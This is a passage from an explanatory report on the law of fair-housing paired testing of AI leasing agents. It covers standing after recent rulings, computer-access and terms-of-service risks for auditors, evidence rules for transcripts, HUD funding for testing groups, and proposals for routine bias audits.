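| M & J Management, August 2024 | Federal trial court, Indiana | Money spent on investigating, and a frustrated mission | Yes |
| Singh Senior Living, January 2025 | Sixth Circuit | Testing, steering and false information | Sent back for more evidence |
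| AION Management, March 2025 | Federal trial court, Delaware | Interference with fair housing services | Yes |
| Deutsche Bank, March 2025 | Federal trial court, Illinois | Counselling and referrals | Yes |
| Bank of America, July 2025 | Federal trial court, Maryland | Diverted resources and a frustrated mission | No |
| CoreLogic, February 2026 | Second Circuit | Advocacy, investigation and education | No |

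The two bank cases are the hardest to reconcile. In both, the National Fair Housing Alliance and 19 local groups accused a bank of neglecting foreclosed homes in non-white neighbourhoods. The Illinois judge found that the neglect made it harder for the groups' counsellors to find homes for clients. The Maryland judge found no injury to the groups' existing work apart from their own response to the bank. The Indiana ruling looks vulnerable because it relied on the kind of spending that the Supreme Court had just rejected.

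A group therefore can't establish standing by paying for 400 pairs of test enquiries. It needs to show that the leasing agent interfered with a service the group already provided, for example by telling its counsellor that a building had no flats for a client. In *Fair Housing Center of Metropolitan Detroit v. Singh Senior Living, LLC*, the Sixth Circuit also left open whether giving testers false information could injure the group that sent them.

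The simplest solution is to find a renter who wanted the flat, as Open Communities did. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee refused to apply the 2024 limits to an individual enforcing his own rights under the Fair Housing Act. A group without such a client can consider a state court, because the Constitution's standing rules bind only federal courts and the Fair Housing Act allows suits in either state or federal court. Some states have looser standing rules.

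### Accounts, terms of service and computer crime

An auditor may need false accounts, which many websites forbid. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and researchers feared that this would include breaking a site's terms. In *Sandvig v. Sessions*, an early ruling in their challenge to the act, the court likened false online profiles to traditional paired testing. Two of the plaintiffs were studying whether real estate websites discriminate.

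In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district judge in Washington, D.C., held that merely breaking a consumer website's terms isn't a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The ACLU of D.C. notes that this was one judge's opinion and that the case ended as moot, without an order protecting the researchers who sued. The next year, the Supreme Court narrowed the act in *Van Buren v. United States* but left open whether a contract can ever define authorised access.

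The legal position changes if the website tells the auditor to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that in 2016 the Ninth Circuit found a company liable for continuing to use Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter, even though users had given the company their passwords.

On 4 August 2026, the same court, the Ninth Circuit, lifted an order Amazon had obtained to bar the shopping agent of Perplexity, an AI company, from its website. The court reasoned that the agent is a tool, so the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's warning that it was deciding only the meaning of access, not who might be liable in other contexts, such as tort claims.

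This ruling helps developers more than auditors. An auditor who instructs an agent to search a listing site is the user, and so is the one who gains access. The court added that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service.

An auditor who breaks no criminal law can still lose a contract claim. In 2022, a federal judge in California found that the data company hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly because its contractors had created false profiles. A more common risk is that the platform will close the auditor's accounts during an audit. An auditor can reduce both risks by using a public chat window that needs no account. After a warning, the auditor should get legal advice before continuing.

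### What makes a result hold up

No published ruling seems to address whether a paired test of an AI agent is admissible, so the rules on electronic records and expert witnesses are the best guide. The party offering a transcript has to show that it is genuine. The tester can testify to that, but a screenshot is easy to fake, so the auditor should also keep the original emails or chat export and calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Federal rules allow a qualified person to certify a copy by its hash instead of testifying at trial.

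Timestamps need equal care, because a claim about delay depends on them. The auditor should record the time of every message in a single time zone and note when the office was open. Recording voice agents raises a legal problem, because California and several other states require everyone's consent to record a confidential call.

Quoting software doesn't by itself make a transcript inadmissible hearsay. If the agent wrote that the flat was already taken, the tester offers the message to show that the agent wrote it, not that it was true. Proof that the flat was available has to come from elsewhere, such as the other tester's transcript or the landlord's records.

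The invented applicants must also have every characteristic that the legal claim requires. In the Singh case, testers asked senior housing providers for sign-language interpreters for fictitious deaf relatives. The trial judge ruled for the providers because the group hadn't shown that its scenarios made an interpreter necessary. The appeals court vacated that decision on standing grounds without reviewing this point. An audit about wheelchair users can fail in the same way if the profile doesn't explain why the applicant needs a particular flat.

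Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, an expert who presents the statistics must show that the data are sufficient and the method is reliable and properly applied. Registering the analysis plan in advance helps answer the charge that the expert chose whichever outcome showed a gap. Publishing the plan could alert the landlord, but some registries will keep a dated plan private until the audit ends.

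The other side will also question how far the results extend. In the Deutsche Bank case, the defendants asked the court to rule on whether the plaintiffs could extrapolate from the properties they had inspected (Midpage, *National Fair Housing Alliance v. Deutsche Bank National Trust*, 2025). An auditor who tests 40 of a vendor's 400 buildings should choose them at random, or limit the claim to those 40.

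Good statistical evidence can succeed in court. In January 2025, the Second Circuit upheld a judgment against New York landlords whose minimum-income rules excluded renters with subsidies, and it rejected the landlords' challenge to the plaintiff's statistical expert. The trial court had awarded the Fair Housing Justice Center $240,540 in compensation and $750,000 in punitive damages. But in the Bank of America case, the groups' disparate impact claim also failed because they hadn't produced enough evidence of a less discriminatory alternative.

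Software may change between the audit and the trial. An outside tester often can't see which model a product uses, but can record the date, the displayed version and any announced updates. The tester can also repeat the same set of paired tests after each update. If the gap in treatment disappears, the earlier transcripts still show how the product treated earlier applicants. But the plaintiff may find it harder to get a court order against future discrimination, and generally can't use the repair itself to prove fault.

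Once a case gets past a motion to dismiss, the plaintiff can usually demand the defendant's records in discovery. The most useful are the landlord's instructions to the agent, the history of changes to the software, and conversations with real applicants. These can show what caused a gap in treatment and how many people it affected. In November 2025, a judge in a copyright case brought by news publishers ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, so the volume of such logs doesn't necessarily prevent their disclosure.

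Logs may disappear before a testing group can obtain them. A company has to preserve relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, and a letter from the group can trigger that duty. The letter also reveals the test, so the group should finish collecting its own data before sending it.

### Who pays for testing

Most fair housing testing depends on HUD's Fair Housing Initiatives Program. Its Private Enforcement Initiative pays non-profit groups to run investigations and tests. These groups handle about three in four housing discrimination complaints.

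The Trump administration has tried several times to cut or redirect this money. In February 2025, HUD terminated 78 grants worth $30 million. A judge ordered HUD to restore the grants, then withdrew the order after a Supreme Court ruling cast doubt on the court's jurisdiction, but HUD kept paying. In July 2025, another judge ordered HUD to award grants that Congress had funded for 2024. The administration then requested no money for the program for 2026, but Congress funded it, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Al Green (2026).

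In July 2026, HUD proposed to put most of the 2025 grant money into five large awards and give the Private Enforcement Initiative nothing. A judge in Boston blocked the plan on 26 August because HUD hadn't given a reasoned explanation for it, as Raymond (2026) reported in *US judge blocks Trump overhaul of funding for fair housing groups*. The ruling didn't cover the rules for 2026 grants, which exclude any organisation that received a grant from the 2023 or 2024 funds. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Fair Housing Groups Nationwide Will Stay Open After Federal Court Ruling* (2026) says the plaintiffs are challenging those rules too.

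HUD has also tried to cancel nearly $56 million in housing counselling grants. A judge temporarily preserved the money on 30 September (Hood-Nuño, 2026, *US Judge blocks housing grant cuts while anti-DEI challenge proceeds*). These grants matter for testing because counselling is the service that most easily gives groups standing to sue. A group that closes its counselling service may keep its testers but lose its ability to sue in federal court.

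Private fair housing groups and the Justice Department processed 20,805 complaints in 2025, down 13% from 24,001 in 2024, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report*. More than 55% of the complaints concerned disability. The figures omit complaints to HUD and its state and local partners because HUD refused to share its data for the first time since the annual reports began in 1996.

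The alliance argues that the decline doesn't mean less discrimination, because funding cuts forced some groups to close temporarily and most to reduce their services. This explanation is plausible, though the alliance has an interest in it because its members depend on the grants. Complaint counts are also a poor measure of discrimination by AI agents, since applicants who don't notice unequal treatment won't complain.

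### Three ways to make audits routine

Civil rights groups are independent of the companies they test and can use the results to file complaints or lawsuits. But they usually see only the finished product. Even a modest audit of a vendor may need hundreds of enquiries, which a group with a few investigators can't repeat after every software update. Groups could share the cost by testing one widely used leasing agent across several cities, which would also produce a better sample than each group testing its local buildings.

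A state could require landlords or software suppliers to commission audits, but as of December 2026 none appears to require a bias audit of housing software. Colorado came closest with its 2024 AI law, which covered housing, as EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) notes, and would have required impact assessments. The state repealed the law in May 2026, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that the replacement drops the assessments.

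The new Colorado law instead requires disclosures about adverse outcomes, which include materially worse prices or terms. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 if the attorney general finishes the required rules by then, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). A legal challenge by the AI company xAI could also delay it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains. A renter might learn from a notice that software contributed to a refusal, but not how the software treated anyone else.

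California's privacy regulations require some businesses to assess the risks of using automated systems for housing decisions. Businesses that used such systems before 2026 have until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment. The assessments do not have to include a paired test or a comparison of acceptance rates.

New York City's law requiring annual bias audits of automated hiring tools, enforced since 2023, shows how such a mandate can fail. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18 (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The law lets employers decide whether their software is covered, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking it. The required audits also compare selection rates by race and sex, which may not reveal whether a tool reacts to a name. A housing law would need to define the covered products clearly and require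 paired tests as well as a comparison of outcomes.

Developers are best placed to run frequent tests, because they can check every update before release. But they also choose the test and the threshold for passing, and can keep a bad result private.

Liability for ignoring known discrimination may discourage a company from testing for it. Congress addressed this problem for mortgage lenders in 1996. A lender can keep the results of certain voluntary self-tests out of a discrimination case if it takes appropriate action to correct any likely violation. This privilege doesn't cover landlords' leasing decisions or the companies that supply landlords' software.
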